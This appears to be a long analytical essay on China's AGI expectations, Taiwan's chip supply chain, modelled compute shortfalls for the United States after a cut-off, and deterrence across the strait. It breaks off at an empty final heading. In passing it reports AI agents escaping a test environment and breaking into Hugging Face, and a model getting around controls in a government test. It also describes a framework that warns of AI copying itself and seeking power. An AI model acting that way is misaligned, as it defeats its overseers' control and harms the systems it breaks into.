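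China's top leaders were already using the term AGI in spring 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, stressed the development of AGI and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi told his colleagues to "face the gaps squarely" and to promote AI research, industry and applications. Zhu quotes this instruction in *AI Empowerment of National Security*. The instruction is good evidence that Xi thought China was behind, though he did not say the gap would become permanent.

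Most official plans are about putting AI to use. The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" strategy in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science, government and daily life. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, calls it an umbrella strategy and notes that it also covers automated research. On 9 October 2026 the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines that called for breakthroughs in AI theory and more computing power, but told officials to avoid bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into high technology. The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports that officials who caused major losses through blind investment would be held accountable. A government preparing an all-out sprint to AGI would be unlikely to threaten officials over excessive investment.

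Chinese regulators have considered the possibility of very sudden AI progress. In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a safety framework describing how AI might make an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials have discussed an abrupt leap as a danger to everyone, and their public warnings do not describe an American victory.

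Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, comes closest to describing such a victory. In an article of 13 September 2026, he called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". He warned that countries with an advantage might cite national security to restrict technology, control industry standards and shut others out, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. This resembles the commitment problem, since he expects the leader to exploit its lead. But commercial and technological exclusion is much less alarming than military domination, and his remedy was for China to control its own core technologies, including chips. The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* reports that he also cited the US war with Iran as proof of AI's value on the battlefield.

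PLA writing is less useful for judging what the military expects of AGI. Zhu Qichao, the scholar at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology who quotes Xi's instruction, presents AI as a way to modernise China's existing national security system. An officer could agree with him and still think AGI is decades away.

### What specialists infer

Specialists disagree about whether China is racing to AGI, partly because they emphasize different documents. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a race misleading and says China puts long-term development first. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) finds Beijing's apparent lack of interest in AGI puzzling, because Chinese and American policymakers mostly agree about what is at stake in other new technologies, such as quantum computing and fusion.

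Other analysts think Beijing is pursuing AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top-priority project within the Party's technology planning. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* concludes that the national government shares the goal of AGI, and that Chinese organisations may reach it by routes other than ever larger models. After the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai released strong new models in 2026, a contributor to The Wire China argued that people had mistaken Beijing's interest in applications for a lack of interest in AGI.

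Both camps may be right, because a government can want AGI without expecting it soon. The closing-window argument depends more on when Beijing expects AGI than on whether Beijing wants it. It also requires Beijing to believe that the first country to build AGI could keep its lead. Evidence that China is investing seriously in AGI therefore supports the argument less than it might seem.

Chinese company leaders sometimes make much bolder claims about AI than officials do. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has said that the industry regards AGI as "a matter of certainty" and that AI will then become superintelligence capable of improving itself, according to High Capacity, Chan's newsletter. Wu's company sells AI services, so his words are weak evidence of what Xi thinks.

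Qian, who gives the most detailed account of how such ideas reach the leadership, describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but does not organise policy around its arrival. Many Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence will require machines that learn by acting in the physical world, through robots, cameras and factories. Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds a version of this view, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, explains in DigiChina's *Forum* that experts use such sessions to inform senior leaders and that Xi uses them to signal his priorities. Xi therefore heard from someone who takes AGI seriously, but the briefing does not show whether he was persuaded.

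If Chinese leaders accept this theory, they are less likely to hold two of the four beliefs. Learning from the physical world is slow, so AGI would be further away than most American companies expect. Computing power would also matter less and China's manufacturing strength more, so Taiwan's factories would be less important to the outcome.

However, Qian suspects that the theory is attractive in China partly because the country is short of chips. Leaders might abandon it quickly if American systems began improving rapidly through software alone. She also warns against reading too much into official language, because Chinese laboratories are already automating AI research without calling it a path to AGI. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely commercial company, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code.

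### Did the events of summer 2026 change Beijing's view?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the controls in a British government test. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called the speed of AI development reckless. These events might have convinced Chinese leaders that a decisive advance in AI was close.

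Chen's article appeared the day after the Anthropic warning and was more specific about the United States than his previous writing. In an earlier article, reported in Liu Zhen's *AI, data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure*, he had warned of cyberattacks and disinformation and called online rumours the most prevalent hazard. In September he named two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

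Chen's first concern in the article was still that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours, and he did not mention human extinction or the American calls to slow down. This fits the argument in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Puel, 2026) that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the Party's need to keep control. A leadership that fears AI could weaken its authority has a reason to be careful with the technology, even if it also fears falling behind.

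State television was somewhat more dramatic, asking on 5 October whether the two countries had reached an AI "turning point" and covering agents that exceeded their instructions. But CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) presented the fear of an AI doomsday as a worry in American society. The guidelines on industrial applications and investment bubbles came out four days later, so the summer's events had not displaced Beijing's economic priorities.

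The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to speak of "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News. This probably doesn't mean Xi has accepted that superintelligence is coming. Trump has ordered the US government to use the phrase for AI in general, and Chinese state television still called the new talks an "artificial intelligence dialogue".

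On 18 November, Xi told business leaders that breakthroughs in new technologies were coming faster and asked for partnerships that would turn innovation into economic growth, according to Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* reports that the next day he urged Trump to work with him on keeping advanced AI under human control. He would not have admitted to fearing an American victory on either occasion. Still, Chinese officials now discuss loss of control and American hacking tools more openly, but what they say about when AGI will arrive has not changed comparably.

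### Would Beijing fight over AI?

The belief that war is better than falling behind has the least supporting evidence. When Chen listed the threats facing China in a Party journal in April 2026, he grouped Taiwan with Tibet and Xinjiang under separatism and treated the technology contest as a separate threat, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). Nothing in the list suggests that he sees Taiwan as a way to win the contest, though he could still connect the two in private.

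Beijing's response to the November chip restrictions also fell far short of war. Its Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, while Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another leader. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Beijing could also let its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire. Reinstating the ban would hurt American industry, and Beijing could suspend it again if the pressure worked. As long as such measures remain useful, Beijing has little reason to attack Taiwan over chips.

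American officials could help to change this. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", as TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* reports. A Chinese leader who took him seriously might conclude that an American lead would be equally disastrous for China. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that this kind of talk could teach Beijing to see AI as a contest it must not lose.

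A government planning an attack would want to hide its reasons, so a change of mind in Beijing might show less in speeches than in its use of chips and money, which is harder to hide. Signs could include letting the H200s held in Hong Kong into mainland China, or moving computing power from many companies into one state project. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) mentions reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models, though Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to keep their models closed. Such limits would suggest that Beijing had begun to treat its best AI as a strategic asset, but they would not show that it intended to fight over another country's AI.

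## Would attacking Taiwan slow American AI?

Cutting off Taiwan's chips would slow the growth of American compute within months, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running. If US compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year and only a tenth of the new supply still arrived, the country would have about a third less compute than expected after six months and three quarters less after two years. An attack would therefore delay an AI milestone a few months away much less than one several years away. It would also hurt China, which buys chips from Taiwan and chipmaking tools from abroad. The evidence on factories comes mostly from company plans and the trade press, and the figures for lost compute are calculated from uncertain assumptions.

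### From a chip's design to the data centre

An American company such as Nvidia usually designs an AI chip, and TSMC makes it by forming circuits on a silicon wafer, a thin disc that it later cuts into individual chips. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chip production at more than 90 percent, and Fortune (2023) put it at 92 percent. Both figures include phone chips. They also cover all of TSMC's production, so they slightly overstate Taiwan's share now that the company also makes chips in Arizona. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in August 2025 that Taiwan made virtually all AI chips.

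The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. According to Tom's Hardware, all HBM comes from SK hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea or from Micron's factories in Taiwan and Japan. The substrates, the small boards on which the finished parts sit, are made mostly in Japan and Taiwan.

TSMC then packages the parts using its CoWoS method. It bonds processors and memory to an interposer, a piece of silicon with very dense wiring, then mounts the result on a substrate and tests it. Every processor that TSMC makes in Phoenix still travels about 7,000 miles to Taiwan for this step.

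| Step | Where it happens in late 2026 | Dependence on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mostly the United States | Low |
| Making the processor | Mostly Taiwan, some in Arizona | Very high |
| Making HBM | South Korea, Japan and Taiwan | Partial |
| Making substrates | Mostly Japan and Taiwan | Partial |
| Packaging TSMC's AI chips | Taiwan | Almost total |
| Running the chips | American data centres | None once installed |

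An attack on Taiwan could therefore stop even the AI chips that TSMC makes in America. There is little spare packaging capacity. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

### What Arizona can replace

TSMC's Arizona campus has grown from a $12 billion project to a $265 billion one, with six chip factories and two packaging plants under way or planned, according to TSMC. Most of it has not been built yet. The first factory began volume production in late 2024 and makes chips including Nvidia's Blackwell. UDN reports that the second should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Monica Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the third will start receiving equipment in September 2027. It could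 contribute to production from 2028 at the earliest. A fifth phase was due to break ground on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026).

Figures for TSMC's Arizona output are scarce. An older report, TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites*, said the first factory would start at 10,000 wafers a month and reach 20,000 at full capacity. Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm committed to buying from it, so AI gets only part of that output. TSMC eventually plans to make about 30 percent of its most advanced chips in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. But it is still expanding faster in Taiwan, with 13 new plants due there over the next several years and five or six overseas, according to UDN.

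American packaging is further behind. *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (Pollard and Brown, 2026) reports that TSMC was still applying for permits for its first Arizona packaging plant in January 2026 and had announced the start of construction by May. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Joseph Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC has also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American company, to expand packaging there. Amkor expects to finish the larger phase of its two-phase campus by the end of 2029.

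These dates can slip. Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) reports that three of six packaging and substrate projects by different companies are aiming for 2029. SK hynix's packaging plant in Indiana is running a year late. Voltgrid News is a little-known outlet, but its dates fit Amkor's own.

Packaging plants also need parts from elsewhere, such as interposers. GlobalFoundries plans to make these for TSMC in New York state from the first half of 2028, under a five-year, $2 billion deal. The deal does not cover bonding the chips to the interposers or assembling the package, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. If Taiwan is cut off before American plants can do every step in volume, more wafers from Arizona will not yield many more usable AI chips.

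Samsung and Intel are the obvious substitutes for TSMC, but Nvidia could not simply send them its existing designs. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that switching takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new manufacturer's technology, make test chips and then wait for the factory to prepare capacity and raise output. Wei has an interest in making customers think it is hard to leave. One of the analysts said several American companies were already working with TSMC's rivals, and those companies would have a head start.

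Intel could probably help sooner with packaging. Its New Mexico site is the only large advanced-packaging operation in the United States, and it mostly packages Intel's own products. Wei has welcomed Intel's newer packaging technology, EMIB-T, because it could relieve some of the demand on TSMC. But packaging capacity in New Mexico is of limited use if nobody outside Taiwan can make enough processors to package.

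### How long replacement would take

Estimates range from under two years to more than twenty, mainly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What would take that long | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Other companies catching up with TSMC | A report cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* |
| 3 years | Getting new iPhones again after one well-placed missile | An expert's warning in a Tom's Hardware headline |
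| More than 5 years | Developing a technology and product, then reaching volume production | TSMC |
| About 15 years | World microprocessor output recovering from "early 2000s levels" | A discussion cited in the same forum post |
| At least 20 years | American independence from Taiwan and China in chips | Tom's Hardware |

The 20-month figure is about technology. Samsung or Intel could plausibly make a chip nearly as good as TSMC's within two years, but making millions of them is a very different task. The 15-year figure is about production volume after the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry, when companies everywhere would be competing for the same tools and engineers. Full independence would take even longer because it means replacing every Taiwanese or Chinese supplier, including those of ordinary chips and materials. None of these estimates gives the most useful number for American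 AI, which is the time needed to restore a large share of AI chip production.

TSMC's record in Arizona is a rough guide to how quickly the United States could replace lost chip production. The company announced its first factory there in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024, more than four years later. The second factory is already built, and TSMC expects to go from installing equipment to volume production in about a year. So the United States could replace some production fairly quickly if a war began when several factory buildings were nearly ready for their equipment. Factories it had not started would take four years or more.

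War could lengthen both times. The Arizona plant imports materials from Taiwan, according to TechPowerUp, and TSMC still does most of its research there. Arizona's managers would have to find new suppliers and solve production problems with little help from Taiwan. But a wartime government could spend far more than TSMC does and skip the usual permits. The five-year estimate assumes normal business conditions, so the wartime figure could be higher or lower.

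### How much compute the United States would lose

Installed chips would keep working if Taiwan's supply were cut off. The US would lose only future deliveries, but that loss would soon matter a great deal because American compute is growing so fast.

Let *g* be the factor by which compute would normally grow each year, *s* the share of new supply that survives, and *t* the time since the cut-off in years. If the country starts with 1 unit of compute, it would normally have *gᵗ* units by time *t*, of which *gᵗ* − 1 are new. After a cut-off it has 1 + *s*(*gᵗ* − 1). The shortfall, as a share of what it would normally have had, is therefore

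(1 − *s*)(1 − 1/*gᵗ*).

With *g* = 2.5 and *s* = 0.1, the shortfall after one year is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4), or 54 percent. It is 33 percent after six months and 76 percent after two years.

The growth rate of 2.5 is an assumption, so the table also uses 57 percent, a cautious alternative based on a revenue forecast. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei forecast that TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators, the processors that do most AI work, would grow by a mid-to-high fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. In July he said growth was now stronger than that but gave no number. Revenue is an imperfect measure of compute. New chips usually do more work per dollar than old ones, so compute probably grows faster than revenue, though rising prices would have the opposite effect.

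| Normal yearly growth | Share of new supply that survives | Shortfall after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | None | 37% | 60% | 84% |
| 2.5-fold | 10% | 33% | 54% | 76% |
| 2.5-fold | 50% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| 1.57-fold | None | 20% | 36% | 59% |
| 1.57-fold | 10% | 18% | 33% | 53% |
| 1.57-fold | 50% | 10% | 18% | 30% |

*Illustrative calculations. The surviving share stays constant throughout.*

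The surviving share is the hardest input to estimate. In the first months of a war in 2027, it could be close to zero, because there would be nowhere to package chips made in Arizona. Later it could rise well above 10 percent. AI accelerators brought in a little under a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If a tenth of TSMC's total output survived outside Taiwan and the US government reserved all of it for AI, that might cover about half of the normal AI supply. This estimate is rough, because AI's share of revenue has probably risen since 2025 and because it assumes the surviving factories could make and package AI chips.

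American companies have few spare chips to cushion the loss. Wei says TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. According to Stratechery, he has also said that AI companies are short of chips, not power. If he is right, American companies would notice a cut-off almost at once, because they would soon have data centres with electricity but no processors.

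A cut-off in chip supply would greatly slow the growth of American compute. If compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and a tenth of new supply still arrives, the country would have as much compute after two years of war as it would normally have after five and a half months. AI progress would slow less, because researchers could still find better ways to use the chips they had.

### Why a nearby milestone is hard to stop

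Beijing's motive to interrupt an American breakthrough would grow as the breakthrough approached, just as a chip cut-off became less useful.

Suppose a leading AI company normally uses 10 percent of American compute. Six months after the cut-off, with total compute a third below trend, it could still get as much as it had planned by raising its share to 15 percent. It could outbid other customers for the extra compute, or Washington could order the reallocation. After a year it would need 22 percent, and after two years 41 percent, which would mean taking compute from a large part of the economy.

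This argument depends on diverting compute. If nobody could divert it, and the milestone needed exactly as much compute as the country would normally have had on the expected date, even a milestone six months away would slip by about a year and a half, and one two years away by more than two years. The cut-off would still delay the nearer milestone less, but the difference would be much smaller. Companies already move compute between serving customers and research, so some diversion seems very likely.

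If China cut off Taiwan's chips at the end of 2027, the PLA's readiness date, and an automated coder would otherwise have arrived in mid-2028, as Kokotajlo expects, American compute would be about a third below trend at that point. That shortfall would probably be too small and come too late to delay the automated coder much. If the milestone were due in mid-2030, as Lifland expects, compute would be about 81 percent below trend, assuming only a tenth of supply survived. But American packaging plants should be opening by then, so more than a tenth would probably survive. An attack would do the most harm to American AI if the milestone were several years away and the new plants were late.

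### Blockade, destroyed plants and captured plants

A blockade would leave Taiwan's factories standing, so its effect on AI depends mostly on how long it lasts. Chips are light and valuable enough to ship by air, so China would have to close Taiwan's airspace as well as its ports. If American compute normally grew 2.5-fold a year and a blockade cut new supply by 90 percent for six months, compute would be 33 percent below trend when the blockade ended. If shipments then returned to their normal path, the gap would shrink to 8 percent eighteen months later, because new supply would by then be much larger than the supply lost. Recovery would be slower if the factories had run short of materials or TSMC had stopped building new ones.

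The wider economic damage could also reduce spending on AI. A blockade would cost the world economy $2 trillion, according to a Rhodium Group estimate that Fortune cited in 2023. That figure is old and covers the whole economy, so it does not show how much data-centre construction would stop.

A blockade could win Beijing concessions that narrow the American lead in AI for longer than a temporary chip shortage would. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Washington might agree to loosen its export controls to end a crisis, or even let China have technology from TSMC or from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. American leaders who did not expect AGI soon might think they were giving up little. China would then gain compute, and the United States would get its chip supply back.

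If fighting destroyed the factories, replacement times would matter much more. The forum writer thinks one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry in a shooting war. Neither country could then bargain over Taiwan's output, and a ceasefire would not restore it. Vision of Humanity expects countries already investing in domestic production to recover best. Both the United States and China are doing so, as are Japan and South Korea.

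For American AI, China's capture of Taiwan's chip factories would at first look much like their destruction, though China might eventually get some of them working. Vision of Humanity argues that control of Taiwan's chip industry would give China unprecedented leverage over the world economy, since Beijing could decide who received chips. But to make the chips, China would need experienced engineers, imported materials and regular maintenance of foreign machines. The forum writer expects China to have great difficulty winning the cooperation of TSMC's staff or training replacements, and so to benefit little. The United States and its allies would also have strong reasons to withhold spare parts.

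### Who would lead afterwards

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think a disruption could give China a chance to catch up or pull ahead. The forum writer is much less sure and calls the discussion of these effects mostly speculation. China depends on Taiwan too, and the United States would almost certainly stop the remaining chip sales to China and crack down harder on smuggling. Chinese factories would probably keep running, but their AI chips are still worse than American designs. The factories also struggle to make these chips in large numbers without advanced lithography machines, which American export controls help keep out of China.

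Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 20, and both would normally grow 2.5-fold a year. In a peaceful first year, the United States would add 150 units and China 30. If a war left the United States with a tenth of its supply of new compute and China with half, each would add 15 units instead. After a year, the American lead would shrink from fivefold to about threefold. China would never overtake at these rates, because both countries would add the same amount each year and the gap would stay at 80 units.

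China would do better if more of its supply came from its own factories, which export controls make more likely. If 80 percent of its supply survived, it would add 24 units in the first year and overtake the United States after about three years. By then the United States should have more factories and packaging plants of its own, unless the war had delayed them. An attack could therefore narrow the American lead considerably without putting China ahead, and the result would depend on which country expanded its domestic production faster.

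China could also try to stop American chip production, for example with cyberattacks on the Arizona plants. The forum writer expects the United States would retaliate against Chinese factories. If neither country could make new chips, the United States might keep its lead because it already had more chips.

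## Could the same forecasts lead Beijing to wait?

A Chinese leader who expects major advances in AI might wait because he thinks China will catch up, because he fears what American AI could do to an invasion fleet, because he can't tell what AI will change, or because he hopes to get Taiwan without a war. On current evidence, China is not clearly catching up. Its best models have stayed roughly seven months behind American ones, and its chips are years behind. There is a better case that he would choose pressure short of war, but it would hold without any AI forecast. Armed forces take years to turn a breakthrough into working weapons, which makes a sudden shift in power less likely and an American lead less useful as a deterrent. The evidence on models and chips comes from tests and production estimates. The other points are only arguments, because nobody has shown that Xi reasons in any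 of these ways.

### Will China catch up?

Beijing has less to gain from attacking if it expects the American lead in AI to last only a few years, because it would then give up little by waiting.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The gap in hacking ability may be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute found recent Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

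In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the overall gap at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. This compared scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks, and the best American model scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and says the gap could grow to nine months. A few points on one test are hard to convert into months, so the estimates in months are more useful here, and they show no steady trend. Individual rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times'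 *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

A country that stays seven months behind its rival in AI is not catching up. Suppose some useful ability of AI systems doubles every seven months. The country then always has half as much of it as its rival. If the doubling time falls to three and a half months, the same seven-month gap leaves the country with a quarter as much.

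Chips are a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Memory should become less scarce by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until then.

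The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, reaches similar figures using assumptions that favour Huawei. It assumes Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent because Nvidia's grows faster. Huawei's actual plan for 2026 is smaller, at up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon that go into its chips), according to unnamed sources in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

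Huawei has brought its next chip forward to early 2027 and plans successors in 2028 and 2029, each with roughly twice the computing power of the one before, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Its Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Three doublings would bring Huawei to 16 quadrillion in 2029, less than a third of Rubin's speed. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which on paper would match about 6,400 Rubins.

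Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier despite this, partly by using foreign chips. American security agencies say the laboratories have also extracted capabilities from American models, which several laboratories deny. Both routes are getting harder. If the US chip rules of November 2026 work, they may also give Beijing less reason to think it will catch up, and therefore less reason to wait.

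Chinese leaders may be more optimistic than these estimates warrant. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), China Daily presented the 3 percent figure as the smallest gap on record. The state newspaper publishes in English, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what Xi's advisers tell him. China could also have reasons to wait that don't depend on catching up in AI. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, expects China to go from three aircraft carriers to nine in ten years, according to The Wire China's interview *Eyck Freymann on Defending Taiwan* (2026).

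### Could an American lead deter an invasion?

American AI could increase China's losses in a landing. Cyberattacks could disrupt the PLA's communications, better surveillance could find its ships sooner, and cheap drones could sink them. Fear of such weapons may deter an attack, but only if Chinese commanders think the weapons already work. If they expect the weapons to start working in 2030, they have a reason to attack before then.

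Cyber weapons come closest to deterring through fear alone, because they need no shipyards and can't be counted by satellite. Tests show an American lead. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another test, on 41 flaws in browser software, the best American models managed to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

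But nobody was defending the simulated network, and its builders had deliberately left a way through. The PLA's command systems would be much harder to attack, but Chinese officers could not be sure they were safe, and that doubt might be enough to make them hesitate. Washington can't easily increase the doubt, because demonstrating a cyber weapon shows the PLA what to repair. In *Defending Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) wants the United States to develop a protocol for signalling its AI capabilities so that China does not miscalculate. The protocol would have to signal cyber capabilities without showing the PLA how to defend against them.

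Drones have to exist in large numbers. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion (Pt. II)*, McKinney, who co-wrote *Deterrence Gap*, estimates that the PLA would need about half a million soldiers on the island to outnumber Taiwan's 169,000 active troops three to one. It would have to land about 50,000 a day. Suppose the defenders sink a share *q* of the fleet each day, along with the troops on board, and China cannot replace the ships. The first day's landing is 50,000 × (1 − *q*), and each later landing shrinks by the same factor. However long the operation lasts, the total cannot exceed

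50,000 × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If the fleet loses 5 percent a day, the PLA can still land half a million soldiers, but it takes about 15 days instead of ten. If the fleet loses 10 percent a day, the PLA can never land more than 450,000. Half a million becomes impossible once daily losses exceed about 9 percent. The example leaves out losses on the beaches and everything an army needs besides soldiers, but it shows why a moderate number of extra drones could decide whether a landing succeeds.

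To have this effect, the drones must be near the strait, with trained crews, before the fleet sails. Freymann thinks the United States could defeat the PLA today, though by an increasingly thin margin. He sees the American problem as fielding technology "at scale, at speed, and under fire", not inventing it. Fewer than 60 percent of American attack submarines are operational. In an interview with the historian Niall Ferguson, published in the Hoover Institution's *Defending Taiwan* (2026), he said American companies could not make drones if they stopped buying parts from China tomorrow. Better AI alone would not remove that dependence.

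### From a breakthrough to a fielded weapon

An AI system might design a better drone in an afternoon, but a military would still have to buy it. Officials have to specify what they want, find the money and sign a contract with a company that may need to build a factory. Engineers then have to connect the drone to existing radars, radios and command systems. Crews need training, and commanders need a doctrine for when to use the drones, how to supply them and what to do when the enemy jams them. Some of these steps can overlap, but exercises often reveal faults that engineers then have to fix.

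China's military modernisation shows how slow the process can be. McKinney says it began in the 1990s and first produced real results around 2014. China now builds about 100 J-20 stealth fighters a year. The American response includes the B-21, a bomber that should be able to get through modern air defences. He expects it to be available around 2030, and puts the cycle in each country at about 15 years. Neither programme depends mainly on AI, and software or small drones should take much less time than a bomber. Even so, Taiwan's legislature has spread the island's drone budget over six years, and ICDS, the Estonian research centre, thinks the PLA's new commanders need a few years just to introduce a joint training system.

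Suppose an automated coder arrives in mid-2028, as Kokotajlo expects, and immediately helps to design a much better drone. If the US military needs three years to field it, the drone reaches the strait in mid-2031. China might field such a drone first. If it starts seven months later but needs only two years, it has the drone after 31 months, five months before the United States. These times are invented, but Freymann says China is expanding its defence industry on an unprecedented scale. China's ability to build quickly may be a better reason for Beijing to wait than the hope of matching American models.

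A long delay between advances in AI and the weapons based on them makes a sudden shift in power less likely, because Chinese leaders could watch the new weapons arrive and build their own. A gradual shift gives them much less reason to fight. The delay also weakens deterrence, because an American laboratory's lead in 2028 would not help American forces stop an invasion that year.

Several programmes finishing together can still be dangerous. McKinney notes that Japan also plans to have a much stronger counter-strike force by 2030, and that Taiwan is modernising. Beijing could decide that attacking now is better than attacking later. He compares this to Germany in 1914, whose leaders thought they could not win a two-front war once Russia finished enlarging its army in 1917. He would rather stagger the improvements, so that deterrence grows a little every year and no single date marks the end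 of China's opportunity.

### Waiting to find out what AI will do

An invasion is very hard to undo, but a government that waits can still invade later. Waiting is therefore valuable when the government expects important news, even if that news is likely to be bad.

Suppose the status quo is worth 0 to Beijing and an attack today is worth 1. Suppose also that within two years AI will have made a landing either easier, so that an attack is worth 4, or much harder, so that it is worth −6, and that both outcomes are equally likely. If Beijing waits to see which happens, it can attack in the first case and keep the status quo in the second. Waiting is therefore worth 2 on average, compared with 1 for attacking today. Committing now to an attack in two years would be worth −1 on average, because Beijing would have to attack even if a landing had become much harder.

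The calculation changes if an American breakthrough would hurt China even if China never attacked. Suppose the breakthrough that protected Taiwan also let the United States dictate terms to China, a loss of 6 for Beijing. The expected loss is 3, so waiting is now worth 2 − 3, or −1. If attacking today would prevent the breakthrough, it is still worth 1, and Beijing should attack. If the American programme would continue anyway, attacking today is worth 1 − 3, or −2, and waiting is better. Taking Taiwan would probably not stop American AI, so uncertainty mostly favours delay.

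Xi also has much to lose. Taiwan is only one part of his project of national rejuvenation, and in The Wire China Freymann doubts that Xi would risk the rest for it. At the Hoover Institution, Freymann described the aim of deterrence as persuading Xi "that today is not the day" and then waiting him out. Philip Zelikow, a historian who commented on the book there, warned that dictators sometimes revise such judgements quickly, for reasons outsiders cannot see. If Xi is waiting because he is uncertain, he may also stop waiting once the uncertainty is resolved.

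### Pressure without war

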